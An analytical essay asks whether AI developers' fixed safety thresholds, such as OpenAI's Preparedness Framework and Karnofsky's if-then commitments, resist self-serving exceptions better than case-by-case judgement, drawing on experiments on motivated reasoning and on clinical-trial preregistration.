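# Whether fixed safety thresholds protect AI developers from rationalising exceptions better than case-by-case judgement

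## Rules fixed in advance and judgement at the time

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models have to decide whether to release each new model and with what protections. Some of the possible harms are very large. For example, a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon or automate attacks on computer systems. Since 2023, several developers have published policies, called safety frameworks, that tie this decision to conditions written down beforehand. A framework sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that trigger a stated duty when a model reaches them, and names the safeguards each threshold requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel from over 30 countries, found that 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments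 are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

The alternative is case-by-case judgement, in which the developer decides each release on all the evidence at the time, with no result fixed in advance. But the people who judge usually want the release, which makes them prone to motivated reasoning. Psychologists have found in experiments that people weigh evidence so that it supports the conclusion they want, often without noticing. A developer whose rival launched last week, for example, has a motive to find its own test results reassuring. A threshold written a year earlier may protect against this or may only move the self-serving reasoning to other decisions, depending on how much is left to decide once the threshold exists.

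Lawyers describe this choice as one between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, and after a crash a court decides what reasonable care required. In *Rules versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by whether the law's content is set before people act or afterwards. He argues that rules typically cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Safety frameworks combine the two.

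### How a safety framework runs

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024) describes an if-then commitment as a promise that, if a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay it until certain protections are in place. (Karnofsky helped to develop the idea. He is married to the president of the AI developer Anthropic, and through her has a financial interest in Anthropic and its rival OpenAI.) A promise to stop training or deployment until the required safeguards exist is called a pause commitment. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious person on producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. If the model's advice would give this person a substantial chance of success, say more than 10 per cent, the developer may offer the model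 only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

The procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has five steps, beginning with automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous capability. Staff test a variant of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, since an attacker would also try to get the most out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability.

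Karnofsky explains that most tests of this kind give the model an easier task than the dangerous one. A model that fails the easier task probably could not do the dangerous one, though passing does not show that it could. A test is saturated once models score too high for it to show that they are below a threshold. The developer then has to find a harder test or argue from other evidence.

The scores then go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, which classifies the model. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials. The two levels are High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly adds to existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions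 of dollars. A model is Critical if it opens a new route to such harm with no ready precedent.

For a High model, staff list the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure whether those safeguards work. Training the model to refuse, monitoring its users and vetting customers guard against malicious people, while limits on the model's permissions guard against it doing harm on its own.

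The panel then uses a Safeguards Report to judge whether the safeguards suffice. At this stage, some developers' frameworks refer to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a public chatbot might claim that novices cannot get help with weapons from it. Narrower claims would support that one, each with its own test results: the model refuses, the monitors catch what gets through, and thieves cannot copy the model. A critic can then challenge a particular claim instead of a general assurance.

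At the final step, approval, the panel only makes a recommendation. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, and the board may reverse it. The public usually learns the reasoning from the system card, a report on tests and safety decisions that a developer publishes with a model.

### Four places where discretion survives

Fixed thresholds still depend on people to apply them. An exception is any step by which a developer avoids what its threshold would require. A developer can make one at four points: classification, interpretation, waiver and amendment. The term does not imply bad faith, and some exceptions are good decisions.

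*Classification* is the finding that a model is above or below the threshold. In OpenAI's text, this finding draws on test scores and on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A panel that doubts the method of an alarming test can therefore give it less weight. Judgement also allows more caution than the scores require. In a precautionary designation, a developer treats a model as over a threshold because it cannot rule out that the model is.

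*Interpretation* concerns what the words of the rule mean. OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to "meaningful" assistance to novices, and the company's duty is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Reasonable people could read either phrase strictly or loosely. Numbers only partly solve this problem. xAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows deployment if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That figure is precise, but xAI built the benchmark, and somebody had to choose which questions count as restricted.

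A *waiver* is a decision to proceed in one case where the rule requires stopping, while leaving the rule in place. OpenAI's framework has no procedure called a waiver, but it allows the company's leadership to reject the panel's advice, accept remaining risk, and decide without the panel. xAI's text is closer to including a waiver, because it allows that the expected benefits of some releases may outweigh the risk a benchmark has identified. Its example is a model with a high risk of malicious cyber use that is released to trusted parties because it would help defenders more than attackers.

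*Amendment* changes the text of the rule. OpenAI calls its framework a living document and plans to review it at least once a year. The panel recommends changes and the leadership decides on them, as they do for releases, so the people a threshold is meant to constrain can also change it.

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its requirements if rivals proceed without similar safeguards. It falls between a waiver and an amendment because it leaves the text unchanged but lowers the requirement for a whole area of capability. Under OpenAI's version, the company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing the requirement does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

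Some of these exceptions are easier for outsiders to see than others. When a developer amends a rule, anyone can compare the old and new published texts. A developer can also leave the rule unchanged and leniently classify a model as below the threshold, in which case critics need the test data to dispute the classification. A developer under pressure would probably drift towards the exceptions that are hardest to see.

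### The case for rules

The main attraction of a fixed threshold is that the developer sets it before a finished model or a launch date is at stake. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable. A company that has set its criterion beforehand can no longer make that argument.

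They also acknowledge that a company that cannot change a threshold has more reason to skew the risk estimates measured against it, and that these estimates are uncertain enough to give a convenient result what they call a "veneer of plausibility". They propose using more varied and external assessors, or splitting the estimate so that one person judges how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another judges how much it helps with releasing it. Assessors who see only one part have less opportunity to influence the overall estimate.

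Fixed rules can also help when the decision-maker is unbiased. The economists Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (1977) that a policymaker who picks the best action at every moment can end up with a worse result than a fixed rule would give, because the policymaker ignores how other people adapt to the way decisions are made. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the standard example of flood relief. Once the water has receded, it is kind and sensible to compensate the victims. Everyone knows this, so a promise of no bailouts is not credible. Taking the example one step further, people then build on the flood plain.

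Something similar is plausibly true inside an AI company. Karnofsky lists planning among the benefits of if-then commitments, because a team that expects a dangerous capability in a given number of years can work out what protections it must have by then. If the team expects management to release the model without those protections, it has less reason to build them in time. If they aren't ready, management has to choose between launching without them and a costly delay, and even a perfectly honest decision-maker might launch.

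Outsiders can compare a developer's actions with a published threshold, but they have little to check if the developer says only that it weighed everything. This advantage is mostly theoretical so far. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, and no standardised external audits of compliance.

### The case for judgement

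A rule written early may fit the facts badly. Karnofsky, who supports setting such rules, grants that many current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two, and that the most important risks may be ones nobody has written down. Legal scholars call this problem, which Kaplow also discusses, over- and underinclusiveness. Because its author had to guess, a rule prohibits some harmless conduct and allows some harmful conduct.

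Capability thresholds can be too strict or too lenient because capability is only a proxy for risk. How much harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies mostly ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and pay less attention to how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict. In aviation, the US regulator limits the probability of harm directly, accepting a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing. AI developers have few past incidents from which to estimate comparable probabilities.

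Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds, which state a likelihood and a severity of harm, should for now inform decisions without determining them. This is sensible given the state of the science, but it gives up much of the protection that thresholds offer. The other considerations they expect to enter the decision include whether a competitor will soon release a similar model, which is the sort of pressure a threshold was supposed to exclude.

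### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. They show how the two methods compare when the threshold binds, and what exceptions do to the comparison.

A hypothetical developer faces 100 release decisions, and in 20 of them the model is unsafe. Using biased case-by-case judgement, the developer releases 8 unsafe models and wrongly stops 2 safe ones. If the developer instead followed a fixed rule whose test is right 90 per cent of the time, for safe and unsafe models alike, it would release 2 unsafe models and stop 26 models in all, 18 of the 20 unsafe ones and 8 of the 80 safe ones.

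| Method | Unsafe models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Biased judgement | 8 | 2 |
| Rule, always obeyed | 2 | 8 |
| Rule, one third of stops waived at random | 8 | 5.3 |
| Rule, half of stops waived at random | 11 | 4 |
| Rule, only the 8 wrong stops waived | 2 | 0 |

Judgement and the obeyed rule make the same number of mistakes, ten each. The rule is better only if releasing an unsafe model is worse than holding back a safe one. That assumption is easy to accept for catastrophic harms, but a developer that loses revenue with every delay may not share it. The rule's value also depends heavily on the test's accuracy. At 70 per cent accuracy, the rule would release 6 unsafe models and stop 24 safe ones, which is a poor trade-off unless the harm is very great.

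Suppose next that the developer waives half of the 26 stops at random. On average, it then releases 9 of the 18 unsafe models that the test caught. With the 2 that the test missed, that makes 11, more than the 8 released under the biased judgement that the rule replaced. If *w* is the share of stops waived, the developer releases an average of 2 + 18*w* unsafe models, which reaches 8 when *w* is one third. At that share, the rule still stops more safe models than judgement did, so the true break-even share is slightly lower. If one unsafe release counts as much as ten wrongful stops, the break-even share is about 31 per cent.

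Random waivers do so much damage because 18 of the 26 models that the test stops are unsafe, compared with one in five of all models. To grant waivers well, a person has to know something that the test does not detect. Someone who knew enough to pick out the 8 wrongly stopped models would do better than both the strict rule and free judgement.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large US city who could override an algorithm's advice on whom to release before trial. When they used this discretion, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The 10 per cent who beat the algorithm seemed to draw on relevant facts that it lacked, and they reacted less to striking but uninformative events,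 such as hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

The comparison with AI is loose. A bail judge has no product to ship, while a developer could grant bad waivers through self-interest as well as poor prediction. But misconduct on bail is common enough to measure, while tests for catastrophic AI capabilities have almost no record of actual harm behind them, so a well-informed person may have more to add. A good waiver would need someone who has that information and no stake in the launch. OpenAI's framework gives the final say to the chief executive, who may well have the information but also has a stake in the launch.

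## Experiments on criteria chosen before or after the facts

A chief executive with a stake in a launch may sincerely believe that it is safe. This is harder to deal with than outright dishonesty, which good records would eventually expose. Psychologists and economists have studied how people reach the conclusion that suits them while believing they have been fair. In one hiring experiment, participants who committed to their criteria before learning an applicant's sex did not discriminate, while those who chose their criteria afterwards did. This is the nearest thing to a laboratory test of a safety threshold, but a later, larger study did not find the bias that commitment had removed in the first experiment.

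### How fair-minded people reach the convenient answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the existing experiments and proposed that people who want a particular conclusion use the beliefs and ways of reasoning most likely to produce it. She also proposed that self-deception is limited because people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable.

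Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990) led students to believe that either extraversion or introversion helps people succeed. The students then described themselves as having more of the favoured trait, but only within limits. Introverts who had heard that extraversion was valuable still rated themselves as less extraverted than extraverts rated themselves. They could apparently remember enough outgoing behaviour to shift their view of themselves, but not enough to reverse it.

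If Kunda is right, a safety threshold helps by removing some of the justifications a manager could have used for launching, but it doesn't reduce the manager's wish to launch. Its value therefore depends on how many other justifications remain.

People can justify a choice by changing how much weight they give each criterion. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) ran six experiments on hiring and college admissions. In one, male participants chose between two candidates for a job at a construction company, one with more education and one with more experience. When participants did not know the candidates' sex, about three quarters chose the better-educated one. About as many did so when that candidate was a man competing with a woman. When the woman had more education, only 43 per cent chose her, and participants were less inclined to call education the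 most important qualification. Norton and colleagues found that people could judge by sex or race this way and still appear unbiased to others and to themselves.

An example with invented scores shows why this works. Suppose that Anna scores 9 out of 10 for education and 5 for experience, while Ben scores 5 and 9. If *w* is the weight on education and 1 − *w* the weight on experience, Anna's total is 5 + 4*w* and Ben's is 9 − 4*w*, so Anna wins whenever *w* is above one half. Weights of 0.45 and 0.55 are both easy to defend, so an evaluator can justify choosing either candidate. If Anna's education score were only 6, she would need a weight above 0.8, which is much harder to defend. A panel that weighs safety tests after seeing the results has similar freedom, and it has the most when the results conflict, which is also when its judgement matters most.

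Vague quantities also make rationalising easier. In *Elastic Justification*, Hsee (1996) studied judgements involving one legitimate factor and another that was tempting but hard to justify. The tempting factor had more influence when the legitimate one was uncertain. Someone who knows only the range of a quantity can choose the convenient end without misreporting anything.

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a 10-point rise in a novice's chance of completing a dangerous procedure, and its tests put the rise between 2 and 12 points. A panel that wants to release the model can call 7 the best estimate, while a more worried panel can point to 12. A precise threshold does not help much when the measurement is this imprecise. Wording such as "meaningful" assistance, in OpenAI's threshold for biology, makes the threshold itself vague as well.

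People can also avoid learning facts that would oblige them to act. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, had participants divide money with an anonymous stranger. In the first version, a participant could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or choose $5 for each of them. In the second, participants still received $6 or $5, but they did not know which choice was better for the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button. Of 32 participants, 14 did not click. Among the 16 whose hidden payoffs matched the first version, 10 took the $6, compared with 5 of the 19 participants in that version.

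This result has replicated well. In *Ignorance by Choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined experiments of this type with 6,531 participants in total and found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choice affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

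An AI developer can do the equivalent by not running a test. A threshold triggers no duty until somebody measures the capability, so even a precise threshold offers little protection if the developer can delay the measurement or test half-heartedly. A framework therefore needs rules about when and how thoroughly to test, as well as what to do with the results.

### Merit redefined to suit the applicant

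In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) tested whether fixing the criteria beforehand prevents this kind of reasoning. Their participants assessed applicants for police chief. Some applications described a streetwise officer, while others described one with more formal education and administrative skill. The researchers also varied the applicant's gender.

Participants described men and women with the same credentials in much the same way. They did not, for example, see a female officer as less tough than an equally tough man. The bias appeared in their account of what the job required. They treated a qualification as more important when the male applicant had it, but did not do the same for the female applicant. An evaluator who had changed what counted as merit in this way could still say truthfully that he had chosen on merit.

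Evaluators who adjusted the criteria in men's favour also tended to consider themselves more objective. This is a problem for any company that defends its judgement by saying that its leaders take safety seriously and try to be impartial. The leaders may well do both, but their belief that they are fair is weak evidence that they are.

In another of the experiments, on hiring a professor of women's studies, participants favoured women and redefined the job's requirements to suit the female applicant. So people adjusted the criteria to fit whichever preference they brought to the task.

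The last experiment added the commitment by asking some participants how important each qualification was before they learned the applicant's sex. Others were asked afterwards. Those who committed first did not discriminate. Uhlmann and Cohen took this as evidence that shifting the criteria helps to cause discrimination. If the criteria had been only an excuse for a choice already made, participants who could no longer adjust them would presumably have found another excuse.

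Nothing forced the participants to follow their earlier ratings. They could have rated education unimportant and then hired the man for his degree, but that would have contradicted what they had said a few minutes before, and this was apparently enough to stop them. This is encouraging for voluntary safety frameworks, which also lack a strong outside enforcer. But the participants had made their commitments themselves, only minutes earlier, whereas executives may have to apply a threshold that is a year old and that someone else wrote.

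### Learning which side one is on

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995) varied when participants acquired a stake in the outcome rather than when the criteria were set. Participants read the file of a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One member of each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately predicted the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy, and the two then tried to negotiate a settlement. Delay cost both money. If they failed to agree, the judge's award determined the payment.

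Everyone read the same file, but some participants learned which side they were on before reading it and the rest learned afterwards. When they knew their side first, plaintiffs predicted awards about $18,500 higher than defendants did. The gap was about $6,900 when they learned it afterwards. In the first group, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent in the second.

The order mattered because people who already have a side read the file differently. Plaintiffs notice the driver's mistakes, while defendants notice the motorcyclist's. People who read the file before they have a side form a view first, so having a side then influences that view less.

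An AI developer cannot easily reproduce that neutral reading. It can write its criteria before the test results arrive, as Uhlmann and Cohen's participants did, but its staff always know they are testing their own company's model. Only an assessor with no stake in the launch can read the evidence neutrally. This is a reason to combine thresholds, which fix the criteria in advance, with outside evaluation.

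Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff also tried to correct the bias in people who already knew their side. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), they told participants about self-serving bias and asked them to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Failures to settle fell from 35 per cent to 4 per cent. This is a point in favour of case-by-case judgement because it suggests a good procedure can reduce bias without fixing the answer in advance. A developer could require its release panel to write out the best case against releasing each model. With repetition, however, the exercise might become a formality, which the experiment could not test.

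People also differ in whether they want protection from their own bias. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, studied advisers who could earn a commission for recommending a particular product. Advisers who learn about the commission before assessing quality have more room to interpret the quality information in favour of that product. In experiments with over 9,000 participants, about 30 per cent preferred to assess quality first, which limited their bias, and over 40 per cent preferred to learn about the commission first, even at a cost to themselves.

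The researchers then assigned some advisers to an order at random. Advisers who wanted to limit their bias succeeded only if they got the order they had asked for, and those who wanted flexibility benefited from it only if they got theirs. The order of information therefore seems to restrain people who would rather keep their flexibility, but they are the least likely to choose that restraint. If developers are similar, the companies that voluntarily set strict thresholds may be the ones that need them least.

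### Failed replications and the role of desire

In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), including Uhlmann, repeated parts of Uhlmann and Cohen's research with a larger sample. The original results did not replicate, and some reversed. Men who assessed candidates for police chief slightly favoured women, by about 0.13 standard deviations. Women showed no consistent preference. The candidate's sex had no overall effect on the criteria that participants endorsed. The team had asked 194 researchers to forecast the results, and 184 wrongly expected the men to discriminate against women.

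Attitudes may have changed in the intervening 15 years, or the original findings may have been flukes. Tierney and colleagues found that participants favoured women more if they strongly rejected sexist beliefs or had taken part in similar studies before. Some of the men may have been trying not to look sexist. Participants who considered themselves highly objective tended to choose criteria that suited the female candidate. They may still have been adjusting their criteria for merit to fit a preference, as the older theory holds, but the preference was now for women. This pattern appeared in one subgroup, so it is weak evidence for that explanation.

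The team took its materials from Uhlmann and Cohen's first experiment and a later paper of theirs, so it did not repeat the commitment experiment. The evidence from that experiment is still weak. If the basic bias does not appear, a commitment has no bias to remove. Even if the bias was real in 2005, showing that something eliminates a bias takes far more data than showing that the bias exists.

Suppose a study needs 100 participants, in two groups of 50, to detect a bias reliably. To test whether commitment eliminates that bias, researchers need four groups: male and female applicants, each with and without commitment. They must then compare two differences, and random error in both doubles the variance of the result. To get the same reliability, they must double each group to 100, for a total of 400 participants. Uhlmann and Cohen's samples were small, so chance could have produced some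 or all of the apparent effect of commitment.

*Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) provides better evidence on commitment itself. In one experiment, parents and people who expected to have children read about studies that compared day care with care at home. One kind of study assigned children at random, and the other matched similar children statistically. Some participants had to say which method was more valid before they learned what the studies had found.

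Participants who had not committed beforehand to which research method was sound tended to reject the study that contradicted their beliefs about child care, while those who had committed showed no such tendency. This is closer to a safety threshold than hiring is, because it tests the effect of fixing a standard of evidence in advance. A parent who does this is much like a developer that decides beforehand which test it will trust.

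However, the bias that commitment removed came from people's beliefs, and apparently not from their wishes. Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) had separated the two in an earlier experiment with the same materials by studying people who thought home care was better for children but planned to use day care. These people favoured whichever method made day care look harmless. When Tierney and colleagues re-analysed Ebersole's much larger sample, they found that people with this conflict judged the studies by their beliefs instead, so there was no wishful thinking for a commitment to reduce. Actual parents, who had more at stake, were no more biased than prospective ones.

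The difference between belief and desire matters because it can be rational to doubt evidence that contradicts a well-founded belief. For example, a person whose bathroom scale shows a gain of 20 kilograms overnight should suspect the scale. *Motivated reasoning* in the strict sense requires a goal other than the truth. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* distinguishes it from confirmation bias, in which existing beliefs shape how a person reads new evidence.

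Researchers have had the same argument about politics. In a meta-analysis of 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants, Ditto and colleagues found that both liberals and conservatives rated the same information more favourably when it supported their side. The average correlation was modest, at about 0.25. Critics replied that we should expect people with different prior beliefs to respond differently. Ditto and colleagues answered in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that scientists and laypeople alike regard such results as demonstrations of bias. That is true, but it does not settle whether the participants reasoned badly.

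Blinding, which means hiding from evaluators whatever might sway them, is a more direct way to find out. The dissertation *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* tested it on political partisans and found that it exposed their biases and reduced them. A developer could likewise have outside experts grade a model's answers without knowing which company made the model or what score would trigger a threshold.

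In an AI company, people's beliefs about a model usually support what they want to do with it. A team that has worked on a model for months may believe it is safe and also want to release it. When an alarming result arrives, the team may doubt the test because they know the model well or because the result is inconvenient, and they may be unable to tell which. A prior commitment limits both reactions, so it protects against wishful thinking but also discards some real knowledge, as rules usually do.

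Together, these experiments make a good case that people avoid inconvenient information and a reasonable case that early commitment changes how they judge evidence. The evidence that commitment removes self-serving bias in particular is weak.

### From one evaluator to a company

In these experiments, the researchers chose the qualifications that participants had to rank, supplied the evidence, recorded each commitment and prevented anyone from revising it. Much of the protection may have come from the researchers doing these jobs, which an AI developer does for itself.

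Uhlmann and Cohen's participants ranked the qualifications before they knew the applicant's sex, so they could not favour a man. A developer writing a safety threshold does not know how its future models will score, but it knows that it will own them and that a strict threshold could delay them. It can therefore make the rule lenient from the start. Writing the rule earlier helps, because the developer is less able to predict which wording will suit it. But an early rule is also more likely to fit the eventual risks badly, so a developer cannot gain impartiality simply by writing its rules further ahead.

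Another difference is that AI developers produce the evidence they judge. Participants could decide how much weight to give an applicant's education, but they could not change it. A developer designs the tests, decides how hard to push the model, and judges whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a poor test. Someone who has committed to a threshold can still be lenient at each of these steps. A firm threshold may even increase the temptation to be lenient, as Koessler and colleagues warned.

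The laboratory commitments also covered only one decision. A company makes release decisions repeatedly. It can rewrite its threshold between them, and it can treat one exception as a precedent for the next, as NASA's managers did before the Challenger disaster. The participants also had far less at stake than a developer, which could lose billions if a model is delayed. Those who chose a police chief gained nothing from the choice, and those in the experiment on hidden payoffs stood to gain one dollar.

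A company might do better than the participants in some respects. If it publishes its threshold, employees can quote it to their managers, and journalists and customers can quote it to the company, whereas evaluators in the laboratory were mostly confronted only with their own earlier answers. A company can also have one group write the threshold and another run the tests. That would recreate some of the separation that the researchers provided, as long as the groups do not all report to someone who wants the launch.

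Working scientists are closer to the developer's position than the participants in these experiments were. They write their own criteria, collect their own data, and often need a particular result for their careers.

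## Research outcomes registered in advance

A cardiologist who has worked on a drug for ten years wants it to succeed. She also chooses what its trial measures, collects the data and writes the report. Trial registration makes her commit publicly to what the trial will measure before the results exist. Leading medical journals have required registration since 2005, so there is a long record of how well people with a stake in the result keep such commitments.

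Before the first patient enrols in a clinical trial, researchers describe it in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov, created under a 1997 US law. They name the primary outcome, the main result by which readers should judge the treatment, such as the number of deaths within five years. They also list secondary outcomes. The database dates each entry and keeps earlier versions. Psychologists and others often register their planned statistical analysis as well, a practice they call preregistration.

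Choosing the main outcome in advance matters because a trial measures many things. Suppose a drug does nothing, and its trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. The chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent. A researcher who picks the main outcome after seeing the results can therefore report success for a useless drug more than one time in five, compared with one time in forty if she has to pick it beforehand.

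A registered outcome also needs a precise definition. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. Depending on the definition, the odds of bleeding in one group ranged from 23 to 94 per cent of the odds in the other, and the results ranged from highly significant to not statistically significant. Researchers who had registered only the word "bleeding" could have chosen any of the eight definitions.

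### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

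One explanation is that some of the earlier researchers chose their main outcome after seeing the data. The later trials lend this some support, because 12 of the 25 reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If those researchers had been free to make that measure their main outcome, the share of successful trials might have been close to what it was before 2000.

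The timing does not prove that registration caused the drop. Registration began for all trials in the sample at about the same time, so there are no later unregistered trials for comparison, and anything else that changed around 2000 could have had the same effect. Kaplan and Irvin doubted that the later drugs were tested against stronger alternatives, since about 60 per cent of trials in both periods used a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. NHLBI had also become more closely involved in designing and running the trials.

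The later trials were also less likely to use an intermediate sign, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, as their main outcome. A drug can improve these signs without saving anyone's life. On a rough count from the list of trials, 4 of the 25 later trials used one, compared with 16 of the 30 earlier trials. This change explains little of the drop, because the drop also appears among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Of these, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards. Registration probably contributed to a fall that large, but these data cannot show how much.

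### Outcomes that changed despite registration

Registration can only have this effect if researchers keep to what they registered. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline under which authors should report every outcome they specified beforehand and declare and explain any change. The team compared each article with the researchers' plan from before the trial began, using the full protocol if it was public and the registry entry if not.

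In 58 of the 67 trials, or 87 per cent, the article departed from the plan in a way that broke the guideline. Thirteen articles left out a primary outcome. The researchers reported just over half of the 818 secondary outcomes they had specified. They also added 365 outcomes, an average of more than five per trial, without telling readers that these were new.

The 87 per cent figure may overstate the problem, since it includes trials whose only fault concerned secondary outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether a change had affected a trial's conclusion. Prieto and colleagues cite two studies that examined the direction of such changes. In an analysis of trials in high-impact journals, 54 of 82 major discrepancies favoured a statistically significant result. In *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* (2019), 130 of 389 registered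 trials had changed a primary outcome, and those trials reported larger treatment effects than the rest. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, although a researcher can also drop an outcome because too few patients came back for the measurement.

The COMPare team then wrote to the journals about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
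| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that any interested reader could compare the documents. That comparison had taken the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA*'s editors said that errors in a registry were more a matter for the people who ran it. Both journals said they lacked space for all the planned outcomes, yet their articles included unplanned ones. *The Lancet* printed most of its letters, after an average delay of 150 days, and its editors never gave their own view. The *BMJ* formally corrected one trial, and no other journal corrected a trial's outcomes.

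The editors of *Annals* published the letters online but warned readers against relying on COMPare's assessments. They argued that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor ones, and that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". They also preferred to check articles against protocols rather than registry entries, which can be vague or out of date. Both are fair points, but no pre-trial protocol was publicly available for any of the five *Annals* trials, so outsiders could not have made that check. When the COMPare team asked for one protocol that the journal had listed as available on request, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. In April 2016 *Annals* began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication with their trials, a change it said it had already planned.

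More recent studies suggest that the problem has persisted. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 registered trials from gastroenterology and liver journals, most often in the timing of measurement. In *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024), the primary outcomes in 124 of 466 publications did not match the registered ones at all, and only four publications gave specific reasons for a discrepancy. Prieto and colleagues estimated that about one third of trials overall have discrepancies, though their literature search was not systematic.

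Some researchers also register too late for registration to constrain them much. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* (2015) examined five psychiatry journals that required authors to register trials before enrolling patients. Of the 181 published trials that should have met this requirement, 21 were unregistered and 61 were registered after the trial started, about half of them at least a year late. A safety threshold has the same weakness if a developer can write or revise it after test results begin to arrive.

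### Journals that accept a study before it has results

Registered reports involve the journal much more. As *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) explains, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. If the plan satisfies the reviewers, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. After that, they may make only minor changes, with the editor's approval. Under the *Registered Reports Guidelines*, reviewers of the finished paper check whether the hypotheses are still the same and whether the researchers followed the planned procedures precisely. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer it.

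Positive results are much less common in registered reports than in ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

Part of this gap may come from which studies researchers choose to submit. Without the registered reports that repeat earlier studies, the share of positive results rises to about 50 per cent. Researchers may also reserve the format for hypotheses they think are unlikely to be confirmed, because the journal has promised to publish even a negative result. The journals that offer the format may also have stricter policies overall, which would make researchers more cautious in their ordinary papers too.

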